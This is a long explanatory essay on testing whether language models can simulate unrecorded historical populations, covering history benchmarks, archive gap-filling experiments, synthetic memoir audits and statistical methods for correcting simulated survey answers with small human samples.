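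Scores for writing in context have risen quickly, from 26 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 44 for GPT-4.1 in 2025 and 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, though GPT-6-Astra did no better. Underwood and colleagues see no reason why the improvement should stop there. They also checked the scoring against six human readers, who agreed with it 69 percent of the time and with one another 67 percent of the time. They estimate that when one model leads another by 10 points, a reader would prefer its answer about 55 percent of the time. If the same relationship held for real passages, readers would prefer them to GPT-5.6's answers only about 59 percent of the time.

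The test still largely leaves out people who didn't write. Underwood and colleagues deliberately added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books printed in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo, but they acknowledge that published writing mostly reflects elite experience. Testing a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would require a different benchmark, which they call "very difficult indeed to construct".

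One of the sample questions asks for a line of dialogue by Yealh-neddy, a villain in an 1892 novel set in Alaska. The correct answer is the line that the American novelist, Carrie Willard, wrote for him. This is a fair test of whether a model can write like Willard, but a model could answer a hundred such questions correctly and have learned only what novelists imagined Alaskans would say.

### Checking against a census

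A census records a few facts about people who wrote nothing. An official went from house to house and wrote down the occupation of a ploughman who could not have written it himself. Researchers can therefore use a census to check a claim about a whole population, at the top of Poibeau's ladder, without relying on published texts.

*What Do Language Models Know About the Past?*, a conference paper from August 2026, compares US census figures from 1850 to 2024 with six models' estimates of the share of workers in each occupation. The models did well for 1850 to 1880 and for 1950 to 2024, but poorly for 1900 to 1940. All six had this weakness, whatever their size or design.

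The paper's explanation is a gap in the training text. Copyright restricts access to many sources from the years between the public domain and the digital age, and there is little about those years on the internet. This explanation fits the 1930s better than the 1900s, because American works published before 1931 are out of copyright. Underwood and colleagues say that the supply of text for training models peaks in the century before 1931.

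Two other explanations seem at least as plausible. Around half of American workers or more were in farming until 1880, so a model could get close to the early figures by knowing that one fact. In the early twentieth century, the mix of jobs was more varied and changing fast.

The census also kept changing what it meant by an occupation. Meyer (2009), in *Who had an occupation?*, explains that the concepts shifted substantially between 1850 and 1940 and only then settled down. Alba Edwards, who ran the occupation statistics from 1910 to 1940, admitted that some technically skilled jobs went down as semiskilled because so many women and children did them. A model with excellent information about what people did at work could still get such a table wrong. (The early censuses had unstable definitions too, so this can't explain the whole pattern.)

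The good results are also hard to interpret, because a model may have memorised the published tables. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that language models knew some recent economic statistics precisely but were less accurate for earlier years. The models in the census study did well on the 1850s, so they may have done more than recall figures. To find out, researchers could ask about combinations that no published table contains, such as the occupations of Irish-born men in one county, and work out the true answer from the individual census returns. Accurate answers would be much better evidence that a model can estimate the make-up of a group nobody counted.

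Even the individual returns leave people out. The U.S. Census Bureau's *1850 Census Instructions to Marshals and Assistant Marshals of the United States* require the occupation of each free male over 15. The schedule for enslaved people has no column for occupation, and "Indians not taxed" don't appear on any schedule. The 1850 occupation figures therefore exclude the enslaved people who grew most of the country's leading export, cotton.

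The 1860 census asked free women for an occupation but missed most of their work. In *Women at work in the United States since 1860* (2021), Chiswick and Robinson looked for women who probably worked without pay in a family farm, shop or craft. Counting them raises the share of free women in the labour force from 16 percent to 56 percent. If 56 percent is right, a model that estimated 16 percent would match the census exactly but be 40 points too low. A model that estimated 40 percent would be much closer to the truth, but testing it against the census would make it look 24 points too high.

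The census test also checks occupations, not beliefs, so even a model that passes it perfectly could be wrong about what people believed. The simulation of the invented district had the right population shares but was 24 points off about the church court.

### Places with few written records

Tests of historical knowledge go much further back than the American census. The largest uses Seshat, a database in which experts and research assistants have recorded what scholars know about more than 600 past societies. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) turned about 36,000 of its entries into questions for seven models. Each question is about whether a society had a certain feature, such as writing or a type of weapon, and whether scholars know this from direct evidence or have inferred it. There are four possible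 answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. The models scored between 33.6 and 46 percent.

GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the models tested, scored 49.2 percent on Latin America, 44.4 on Europe, 42.6 on sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0 on Oceania. If the amount of written history mattered most, we would expect Europe to score higher. More surprisingly, the model scored 55.3 percent on questions about 8000 to 6000 BCE and only 38.7 percent on those about the years since 1500. The early questions are probably just easier, since it doesn't take much expertise to know that a society of 7000 BCE had no writing. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that a model could simulate the people of Doggerland.

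All seven models are now old, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, which collects results for the test, lists no others. Newer models do far better on a different history test. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exam, on which human candidates averaged 44 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 96 percent. The other six models scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history, but the gap was negligible for the top two. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) had found that scores dropped sharply from Western to global topics across five earlier tests. The best models seem to have closed most of that gap, at least for a country as well documented as Poland.

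Models still made mistakes on a question that showed several documents and asked which came first. They often worked out the order from the events described and ignored when the documents were written. Trzoss and colleagues call this source decontextualization. It is a serious fault in a simulation built on hostile testimony, where a sentence about peasants may be better evidence about the inquisitor who wrote it down than about the peasants.

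Seshat's distinction between evidence and inference is the part of these tests most relevant to unrecorded people. A model that could reliably label which answers scholars have inferred would be much safer for historians to use than one that presents every answer with equal confidence. In 2024, none of the models could do this well.

### What each test can support

| Kind of claim | Example | Suitable test |
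|---|---|---|
| Style | This could pass for American prose of 1884 | A dating model, or experts choosing the real passage |
| Knowledge | This society had no writing | Seshat, school exams, Chronologic's factual questions |
| A writer's viewpoint | An Indian nationalist in 1922 would have credited Indians | Chronologic's writing tasks |
| A population's composition | Half the recorded workers were farmers | Census figures |

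A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. When Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on period text, its writing improved and its score for matching the date rose from 65.8 to 98.9, but its score for filling gaps fell from 65.6 to 38.9 and its knowledge also declined. A researcher who picks a model for its convincing Victorian prose could easily end up with one that has weaker knowledge of the period.

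None of the four covers the kind of claim people usually want from a simulation, such as that most farm labourers held a certain opinion. The nearest thing to a test might be a record of what ordinary people did when they had some choice. On 30 March 1851, for example, officials tried to count attendance at every place of worship in England and Wales. Those counts include people who could not sign their names, and choosing the Methodist chapel over the parish church is at least better evidence of belief than ploughing is. The national totals are probably in every large model's training text, so a tester would do better to use individual parishes and check whether the model predicts their attendance more accurately than the county average does. Even then, attendance is imperfect evidence of belief, since some labourers went to church because the landlord expected it.

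## Asking models to supply events missing from an archive

Historians of obscure people often have a handful of dated events from one life and nothing in between. Sui and colleagues tested whether language models can fill these gaps, as part of their proposal for "critical confabulation". They use "confabulation" to mean fluently inventing a coherent story to fill a gap. Models already do this, and the researchers asked whether it can be useful when the surrounding evidence limits what a model can plausibly invent.

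### How the test works

The documents came from the Black Writing and Thought Collection, which holds 20,686 texts from the early 1700s onwards, including speeches, letters, interviews and trial transcripts. Sui and colleagues call the collection mostly unpublished but also write that much of it had appeared in print before.

A model trained on these texts might reproduce the answers from memory, so the researchers built the test around OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. They searched that data for every sentence in the collection and removed any document with 100 or more matches, about a fifth of the total. As a check, they had OLMo-2 continue 500 of the removed documents and 500 of the others. Its continuations were slightly closer to the real text for the removed documents, as expected if it had been trained on them.

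Next they looked for people who appeared in at least three of the remaining documents but whose names were rare in the collection and came up fewer than 100 times in OLMo-2's training data. Dropping people the documents mentioned only in passing left 156. OpenAI's o3 model read everything about each person and wrote a timeline of one-sentence events, typically about six. Three specialists in African American studies checked 30 of the timelines and found 98.3 percent of the event summaries correct, but only two thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

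The researchers then replaced one event with a blank, gave a model the rest of the timeline and the date range of the missing event, and asked it to supply the missing sentence. In half the runs, they also told the model what type of event it was, such as a job or a change of opinion.

### What counts as a correct answer

Two sentences can describe the same event in different words, so the researchers used software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its storyline. If a is the list for the model's answer and b the list for the real event, their similarity is

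cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. An undergraduate history student compared OLMo-2's answers with the real events in 30 timelines and marked each answer as similar or different. The researchers chose the cut-off that best reproduced those marks, 0.7313, and counted any answer above it as correct.

The cut-off scored 0.805 on a measure of agreement with the student (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect), so the automatic score still made a fair number of mistakes. These matter most when few answers are right. Suppose the software wrongly accepts a fifth of the bad answers and wrongly rejects a fifth of the good ones. Then

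share accepted = 0.8 × share really right + 0.2 × share really wrong.

If 60 percent of answers pass the test, about 67 percent of all answers are right, but if 25 percent pass, only about 8 percent of all answers are right. The true error rates may be different, but when few answers pass, most of those that do could easily be false positives.

### The results

Most models scored below 50 percent. The table shows the share of answers that passed when the model was given the type of event. It covers the plain instruction and four of the six prompt variations the researchers tried.

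| Model | Plain instruction | Told to consult a named document | Told it is an important historian on a mission | Told it is a storyteller in a group discussion | Told to write something plausible but false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 55.5 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 45.4 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 26.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 48.4 | 50.8 | 34.3 | 36.1 | 39.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 38.5 | 39.0 | 58.8 | 33.7 | 24.5 |

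GPT-5-chat, a 2025 model, scored highest at 59.7 percent. OLMo-2-7B came within a point of it with the prompt about an important historian, but the same prompt cut the larger OLMo-2-32B's score by 14 points. Sui and colleagues could see which prompt suited which model because they had the answers, but a historian with a real gap in the archive has no answers to check against and so has no way to choose a prompt.

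The second prompt worked most reliably. It named the title, collection and publication year of a document and told the model to use its contents, without supplying them. Sui and colleagues meant this to encourage invention, but a title can also reveal what a document is about, and a document that was never written has no title to include in the prompt.

In the last column, where the prompt asked GPT-5-chat for a factually incorrect answer, 41.7 percent of its answers still counted as correct. Some may have been right by accident, since the model didn't know which answer to avoid, and the prompt also asked for the exact missing event. But the result suggests that an answer can pass this test even when a good deal of it is deliberately false.

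The models did best on a person's jobs and positions, where 44.8 percent of answers passed on average. They did worst on what Sui and colleagues call cognitive events (beliefs, intentions and changes of opinion), where 24.9 percent passed. The researchers suggest that the surrounding events reveal less about a person's opinions than about their career. This is a problem for simulating people who left no record, because simulations are usually meant to show what people thought. If the software's error rates were similar to those in the calculation above, the models hardly ever got an opinion right.

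More information about a person didn't clearly improve accuracy either. Accuracy was lower for people with long timelines than for people with short ones, perhaps because the longer timelines contained more specific events.

### The killing of Tyrone Guyton

One of the paper's examples is Tyrone Guyton, a black 14-year-old whom police from Emeryville, California, killed in November 1973. According to The E'ville Eye's *The 1973 Emeryville Police Killing of 14-Year-Old Tyrone Guyton* (2020), detectives chased and rammed the car he was driving, then shot him after he fled on foot. About a week later, a grand jury refused to indict three officers, citing a lack of evidence. In May 1974, 2,000 people attended a rally in his support.

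Suppose the missing event is the grand jury's decision. One invented answer is that a grand jury declined to charge two officers because they had acted in self-defence. The outcome is right, but the number of officers and the reason are wrong. This answer would probably pass, because the student's instructions were to accept answers that captured the gist. Another invented answer is that a grand jury indicted the officers. The student would have had to reject it, but software could still give it a high score because it shares its characters, setting and most of its words with the truth. A high score therefore means that the answer's story is similar to the true one, and a historian would still have to check every fact in it.

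Even a correct answer may show little knowledge of Guyton. Anyone who knows that American grand juries seldom indict police officers could guess what this grand jury decided. The same reasoning would be less useful for predicting what happened later. Guyton's mother sued, and in 1981 a federal judge ruled that the officers had acted with "callous disregard" for his life and awarded her $200,000. A model that predicts the usual outcome will tend to miss the events that made a person's life unusual, which are often why a historian is interested in that person.

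The timeline also seems to contain a mistake. It has three policemen shooting Guyton, while Patel (1981), in *Guyton v. Phillips*, the judgment in his mother's case, attributes the fatal wounds to two. According to the E'ville Eye, three officers fired but only two hit him. The mistake may well have been in the documents o3 read, because the E'ville Eye article quotes a lawyer who worked on the case saying that three detectives shot Guyton in the back. An answer that got this detail right would be slightly less similar to the supposed truth.

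Guyton was not unknown either. The article and the judgment are both online, and the 100-mention limit allowed for some coverage in OLMo-2's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on GPT-5-chat. Sui and colleagues found that models with undisclosed training data had no significant advantage over comparable OLMo-2 models, but they didn't include GPT-5-chat in that comparison.

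### From hidden events to real gaps

Every event in this test had survived in a document, and the researchers chose which one to hide without regard to why events go missing. The test is therefore more like the flood in the invented district than like the plantation books that left out sickly babies.

Guyton's case shows how much the difference could matter. The police said he had fired two shots at them, but nobody found a gun, bullets or casings at the scene. The judge heard that the witness who supported their story was an informant for one of the detectives. If only the police account had survived, a model asked what happened just before the officers fired would probably have answered that Guyton shot at them, and the surviving documents would have given it good grounds for that answer.

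A harder version of the test could imitate this by removing the events recorded by a person's family and supporters, leaving those recorded by police and courts, and checking whether the models recover the missing ones. Sui and colleagues made the test harder in another way, by hiding two or three consecutive events instead of one. The models' answers became less similar to the truth as the gap grew. A woman who appears only once, in a list of a dead man's property, has no recorded events on either side of the gap.

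Comparing several models would not reliably reveal a bad guess. Only 2.2 percent of events were guessed correctly by all 19 models in the test, while 38.5 percent were missed by at least 15. If each model had missed 60 percent of events independently of the others, at least 15 models would have missed the same event only about 7 percent of the time. Some events were evidently hard for nearly every model, and the researchers found nothing in the collection's catalogue data to explain which ones.

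All of these models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher. They might interpret the surrounding evidence better and draw on more information about the period.

### Guesses that help a historian search

Sui and colleagues want models to find likely gaps in archives too large for anyone to read, and then to suggest several possibilities that fit the evidence. A scholar would investigate these guesses rather than print them as history.

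Using a model to suggest events missing from an archive is sensible because historians can check the suggestions. If a model suggests that a grand jury considered the Guyton case, a historian can ask the court for its records. The search might waste an afternoon, but if the suggestion is right, it leads to a document, which then becomes the evidence. A 40 percent success rate would be excellent for this purpose, and even 10 percent might be worthwhile.

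The experiment tests only part of the proposal. The researchers told the models where each gap was and left the harder job of finding gaps to future work. They also scored one answer at a time, so the results don't show how often a list of five suggestions would include the real event. In two of the prompts, they told models to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference", which is nearly the opposite of Hartman's restraint. A list of possibilities, with a note on which archive might confirm each one, would be more useful to a historian.

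### Building ordinary people from records

Simulating Breen's thousand French people would require filling many gaps at once, because parish, probate and court records give only scattered details about most people.

A study of a living person suggests what models might produce when asked to supply missing events. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, examined 366 first-person anecdotes about her own life that ChatGPT had written for a gift book. The model had received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. Another language model compared the anecdotes with her memoirs, talks and other records, and could confirm the scene in only 12 of them. It found a real person or setting in an invented scene in 227, and a contradiction with the record in 19. When Renze gave newer models extracts from her records in the prompt, 83.3 percent of their entries still failed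 the check.

This evidence comes from one life, and a scene that nobody can confirm may still have happened. AI raters also disagreed about how many of the failures mixed real settings with invented scenes. But that mixture is the most likely fault in a composite Frenchman. A reader who finds a simulated cooper's trade, parish and debt to the miller in the archive may also trust the cooper's memory of a quarrel with the miller, which the model made up.

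A composite may also combine real details that never occurred together in one person, such as a trade from one man's inventory and a grievance from another man's testimony. Silicon samples of living Americans had this problem even when each answer was about as common as it should have been.

In his newsletter, Res Obscura, Breen also makes some suggestions that would be easier to test, such as rerunning debates in Congress or Parliament with simulated members based on their own speeches and letters. Researchers could use only papers from before a vote and check whether the simulation predicts members' votes better than party affiliation does. They could run a similar test for ordinary people by hiding a villager's court testimony and asking a model to predict it from his other records. Good predictions would support using the method for other villagers who might have testified but didn't,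 but would be weaker evidence that it works for people whom no court ever called.

### Treating the mistakes as evidence

*TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) treats a historical model's inventions as something to interpret. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained a small model (1.2 billion parameters) on 136,302 mostly British documents from 1800 to 1875, and then gave it words for things that did not yet exist. For "computer", it produced a description of an enlarged and "hypertrophied" right lung.

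Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that the model linked computers to diseased lungs by logical inference from Victorian ideas. On their account, it moved from computers to calculation, then to statistics of births and deaths, and then to diseased lungs. They call this process ontological repair and think such answers show how Victorians connected ideas.

A simpler explanation is that small models often wander off the subject, and over 7 percent of the documents were medical. "Computer" was also an ordinary, if uncommon, word at the time for a person who did calculations, so a Victorian could have answered the question. To test their interpretation, the researchers could give the model the word "computer" and a made-up word a thousand times each. If lungs came up equally often for both, the chain of ideas would be the researchers' own. If they came up much more often after "computer", it would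 be worth searching the documents for the connection.

Their small test with human readers is more useful. Two literary scholars each judged ten real Victorian passages and ten written by the model. One spotted every machine-written passage, while the other mistook four for real, including a dull one about parish life that he accepted because it was "Boring as hell". Both also mistook real passages for the model's, on average 45 percent of the time. One suspected that a Dickens passage was machine-written because it contained the phrase "brick-and-mortar", which he thought came from the 1990s.

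With two readers and 20 passages, the exact figures mean little. A historian who plans to discard implausible inventions by eye should still worry, because they might also discard passages that Dickens wrote.

### Simulated historical figures

Companies and museums already offer conversations with simulated people from the past, usually famous ones. Defenders argue that even an imperfect conversation can interest a student who would never open a biography, which is probably true of some students. Critics reply that such a chatbot sounds as authoritative as an eyewitness, while users can't see the choices made by the people who wrote its instructions and trained its model.

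Breen adds that a model has no special access to the inner life of the people whose words it learned from. It will write historical fiction if asked about Lincoln's experience of depression. Safety training can also make commercial models' fiction bland. In 2025, an Anne Frank chatbot made for classrooms by the company SchoolAI avoided naming the Nazis as responsible for her death and recommended learning from the past instead of focusing on blame.

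The flaw in that answer is easy to see because Frank left a diary and historians have documented how she died. If the same software played a girl who died beside her and left nothing, its answers could be just as evasive, and nobody could cite a document to prove it. A more honest design would drop the first person, guide users through the surviving documents, and make clear where those documents end.

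## Correcting simulations with a small human sample

A historian can check a single event suggested by a simulation by looking for one document, but checking what the simulation implies about a whole population requires answers from at least some of its members. Researchers who have a few such answers can treat each simulated answer as a measurement that is easy to obtain but may be wrong, and use the human answers to estimate the average error.

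The main appeal of simulated responses is their low cost. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) estimate that a typical survey response costs several dollars, while a model's prediction of one often costs less than a cent. But uncorrected predictions can mislead even when most of them are right. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a language model's labels were 90 percent accurate, yet when researchers used them uncorrected in a regression, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This can happen when a model's errors run in different directions for different groups.

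### The basic correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name. A researcher simulates answers for a large group, then puts the same question to a small random sample of real people from that group. The model also simulates the people in the sample, so the researcher has two answers for each of them. Then

corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample.

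Suppose a model simulates 10,000 residents of a present-day town, and 60 percent of them approve of the local court. A researcher interviews 100 real residents chosen at random and compares their answers with the simulated ones.

| | Person approves | Person disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation approves | 26 | 34 |
| Simulation disapproves | 9 | 31 |

The simulation has 60 of the 100 approving, but only 35 really do. The human answers therefore run 25 points lower on average, and the corrected estimate for the town is 60 − 25, or 35 percent. Its 95 percent margin of error is

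1.96 × √(variance of the differences / people interviewed + variance of the simulated answers / people simulated).

The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 10,000 simulated people the second term is negligible, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × 0.6 / √100, or about 12 points.

The model doesn't have to be any good for this to work. If it had been 50 points too high, the interviews would have shown that too. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976, and that they already knew it gave valid results with a bad model. (Angelopoulos and colleagues mention the connection as well.)

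### When the people alone would do better

In this example, the researcher would have done better to use only the 100 interviews, which also give an estimate of 35 percent but with a margin of error of about 9 points instead of 12. The simulated answers disagreed with the real ones so often that including them added more noise than it removed.

Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, fixes this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the simulation counts:

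estimate = human average + λ × (average simulated answer for everyone − average simulated answer for the human sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the simulated answers. The best λ for estimating an average is the covariance of the human and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones. In the town, this is about 0.2, which reduces the margin of error from 9.3 points to 9.1, about as much as five extra interviews would.

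The formula also helps explain why the gain is so small. Adding 20 points to every simulated answer would not change the estimate, because both simulated averages would rise by the same amount. The human sample alone therefore sets the overall level. The model helps only as far as it can predict differences between people, and models have generally been worse at this than at predicting typical answers.

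Researchers have found similarly modest gains with real data. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose studies that use people as the gold standard and add model predictions as "potentially informative observations". They measure the benefit by effective sample size, the number of human answers that would give the same precision alone. In one application, described by Hullman and colleagues, they added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combined sample was only as precise as 11,275 human decisions at most.

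Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, call the correction rectification. They tested it on three American survey questions, about calorie intake, living standards and the Supreme Court, using GPT-4o mini and three small open models. Without correction, the four simulation methods missed the true average by 35 to 86 percent of its value. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight, the error fell to between 3 and 5 percent.

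The average weights were only 0.05 to 0.3, so most of the credit for that result belongs to the 100 people, not the simulation. The effective sample size rose by 14 percent in the best case and by 1 to 7 percent on average. Without tuning, it fell by about a third or more. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has interviewed enough people to measure a model's error might do just as well without the model, and for many surveys the answer is probably yes.

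The method may be more useful to historians when the model reads documents than when it imitates people, because human readers usually agree about a text more than people agree about politics. Suppose a model marks which of 20,000 court statements mention a beating. A historian reads 400 of them at random and finds that the model got about 5 percent wrong, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. If 30 percent of the statements mention beatings, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 2 points. The 400 readings alone would give a margin of 4.5 points, and the historian would have to read roughly 1,500 statements to match the corrected estimate without the model. The result describes only the people in the court files.

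### The wrong sample, or none

A correction that works for a whole population can fail for some of its subgroups. Krsteski and colleagues trained a model on the diet survey and applied one overall correction to seven subgroups. The error shrank for six of them but grew from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

Mozer shows why more data won't fix this problem. Suppose a model's estimates are 10 points too high for men and 30 points too high for women. A shared correction based on equal numbers of men and women subtracts 20 points from both, leaving men 10 points too low and women 10 points too high. The estimated gap between them is still off by 20 points, however many people the researcher interviews. Fixing it requires a separate correction for each group, based on human answers from that group.

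The correction needs human responses, and an unrecorded population has none. Tuning doesn't help, because the weighted formula also starts from a human average. A researcher who reports the simulated figure anyway is in effect setting the correction to zero, which assumes that the model is right on average.

A sample of people who did leave records may not correct a simulation's error about people who didn't. In the invented district, a simulation that had learned perfectly from the 200 letter-writers gave 60 percent approval among the 800 people who left no letters, when the true figure is 30 percent. If the same model simulates the letter-writers, it gives 70 percent, matching their letters. The average difference is zero, so the "corrected" estimate for the other 800 is still 60 percent. Its margin is about 8 points if the individual differences vary as much as they did in the town. Finding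 more letters would shrink the margin without moving the estimate closer to the truth.

The borrowed correction requires the model's errors to be alike in the two groups. This is the transfer assumption applied to the model's errors instead of people's opinions. Hullman and colleagues note that valid reweighting can make up for some differences between the sample and the target, but only where the two overlap.

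Mozer recommends asking how much the model's errors would have to differ between the two groups before a finding no longer held. Here, the claim that most of the 800 approved would fail if the model overestimated their approval by just 10 points more than it overestimated the letter-writers'. Historians can debate whether a 10-point difference is likely, which seems much more useful than relying on an 8-point margin that doesn't account for such a difference.

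### How many people is a model worth?

Another approach needs no human answers to the question being studied. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) start from the problem that big simulations look more precise than they are. The town's 10,000 simulated answers have a margin of error of only 1 point. With just 14 of them, the margin would be about 26 points, and the interval would usually stretch far enough from 60 percent to include 35. The sensible number of simulated answers to use therefore depends on how wrong the model tends to be.

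To find that number, Huang and colleagues take a bank of similar questions that real people have already answered. They simulate answers to every question and look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the interval still contains the human average for nearly all the questions. They use wider intervals than usual and adjust the number for this. They compare the model to a call centre with a hidden staff drawn at random from the population, where repeated calls can only reveal the views of the people who work there.

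Researchers tested eight models on 385 opinion questions that Pew had put to Americans. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best, and its simulated answers were about as informative as a random sample of 58 people. GPT-5 mini, the newest of the eight, did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models also predicted how many pupils would correctly answer each of 412 school mathematics questions, and there each model was about as informative as a sample of 20 pupils or fewer. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with a random sample of 58 people and about 22 with a sample of 20.

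An estimate as good as 58 random Gauls would delight any historian of Gaul. But the figure of 58 comes from Americans' answers to American questions. The guarantee behind it assumes that the new question resembles those in the bank and that people from the target population answered them. The mathematics results show how little the number carries over from one subject to another, even among the living. (Perhaps a model that can solve a problem is bad at making a twelve-year-old's mistakes, which would also be a worry for anyone simulating a doctor of 1914.)

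The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. If the intervals miss on 5 percent of 385 questions, all of the roughly 19 misses could be on questions about women and work.

### What could stand in for the sample

Nobody can fill such a bank with medieval labourers' opinions, but historians know other things about people who could not write. Each of these facts could serve as a test question with a known answer. If a simulation got many of these questions wrong, there would be little reason to trust its other answers.

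Census returns are the best of these where they exist. Historians can use them to check claims about households, birthplaces and work, though work raises the same problems of definition as in the occupation study. If simulated elderly labourers mostly live with their children, a historian can draw 100 elderly labourers at random from the original returns and count how many did. This allows the full correction, including its margin of error, for people who left no writing of their own. It is most useful where nobody has transcribed the returns, since a complete count would make the simulation unnecessary.

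Historians can use wages and prices to check claims about what people could afford and what terms they accepted. A simulated reaper might say she would refuse harvest work below a certain rate, while an estate's accounts show dozens of women taking it for less. The accounts don't show whether those women thought the rate was fair, because someone with hungry children may accept a wage she resents.

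Skeletons provide evidence about people who appear in no written record, including the hunters of Doggerland. Researchers can use bones and teeth to test a simulation's claims about diet, childhood illness, injury and migration. If simulated villagers describe well-fed childhoods, but half the adult teeth in the churchyard have the defects that form when illness or hunger interrupts growth, the simulation is probably wrong. A cemetery is an imperfect sample, though, because children who died at six were often sicker than those who survived.

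Letters discovered later are the closest substitute for a human sample, because they contain opinions. Since 1951, archaeologists have dug up more than a thousand birch-bark letters in Novgorod, Russia, many of them from ordinary townspeople writing about debts, errands and family quarrels. Researchers could have used these letters to test a simulation of the townspeople made before the discovery, at least on the subjects they wrote about. But such a find only adds some people to the written record, and their neighbours who sent no letters are still missing from it.

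Historians can use oral tradition to check claims about events, kinship, customs and the values a community wanted to pass on. It may be the only source here that preserves a view held by people who did not write. As with the guides at Sans Souci, historians can estimate its reliability by comparing it with written accounts where the two overlap. They also have to make sure that the model did not learn the tradition from a published version, because if it did, its agreement with the storyteller would not be evidence that the simulation is accurate.

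None of these gives the average difference between human and simulated answers about a private opinion. But researchers can measure both behaviour and attitudes in living groups, so they could test whether models that get the behaviour right usually get the attitudes right too. If they do, census and wage data would be much more useful for checking simulations.

### Freezing the predictions first

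Researchers can use some archives to test whether a simulation's errors about people who wrote carry over to people who didn't. English church courts took written statements from witnesses, who then signed or made a mark. A clerk usually recorded the witness's age, occupation and parish at the top of each statement. Many of these statements remain untranscribed, so no model can have learned them.

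A test could use disputes about whether a couple had promised to marry, to measure what share of witnesses mentioned the parents' consent. One researcher would transcribe only the headings of the witness statements and note whether each witness signed or made a mark. A model would then predict whether each statement mentioned consent. The team should use a downloaded model because, as Mozer warns, companies often update their models without notice, which can change the errors halfway through a study.

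Before anyone read the statements, the team would deposit the predictions, prompts and scoring rules with a third party, along with two rival forecasts. One forecast would come from a specialist in the period, and the other would repeat the average from another court's published records. The team would then open the boxes and transcribe a random selection of statements. Two readers who had not seen the predictions would decide which statements mentioned consent.

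The most important result would be how the model's average error for witnesses who signed compares with its average error for those who made a mark. Suppose it overpredicted mentions of consent by 12 points for witnesses who signed and by 14 for those who made a mark. Using the signers' data to correct the predictions for the other group would leave an error of 2 points. If the figures were 12 and 35, the same correction would leave an error of 23 points. With 300 witnesses in each group, and if the model's errors varied as much from person to person as they did in the town, the researchers would know the gap between the two averages to within about 10 points.

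Even the witnesses who signed with a mark had a clerk to write for them, and one side in the dispute had usually chosen these witnesses. The test would still leave out a servant whom nobody called to court. But if teams ran it in twenty courts and the two errors were close in nearly all of them, historians would have some evidence for borrowing a correction from people who could write, which they can now only assume is valid. If the two errors often differed by 20 points or more, historians would know not to borrow one.
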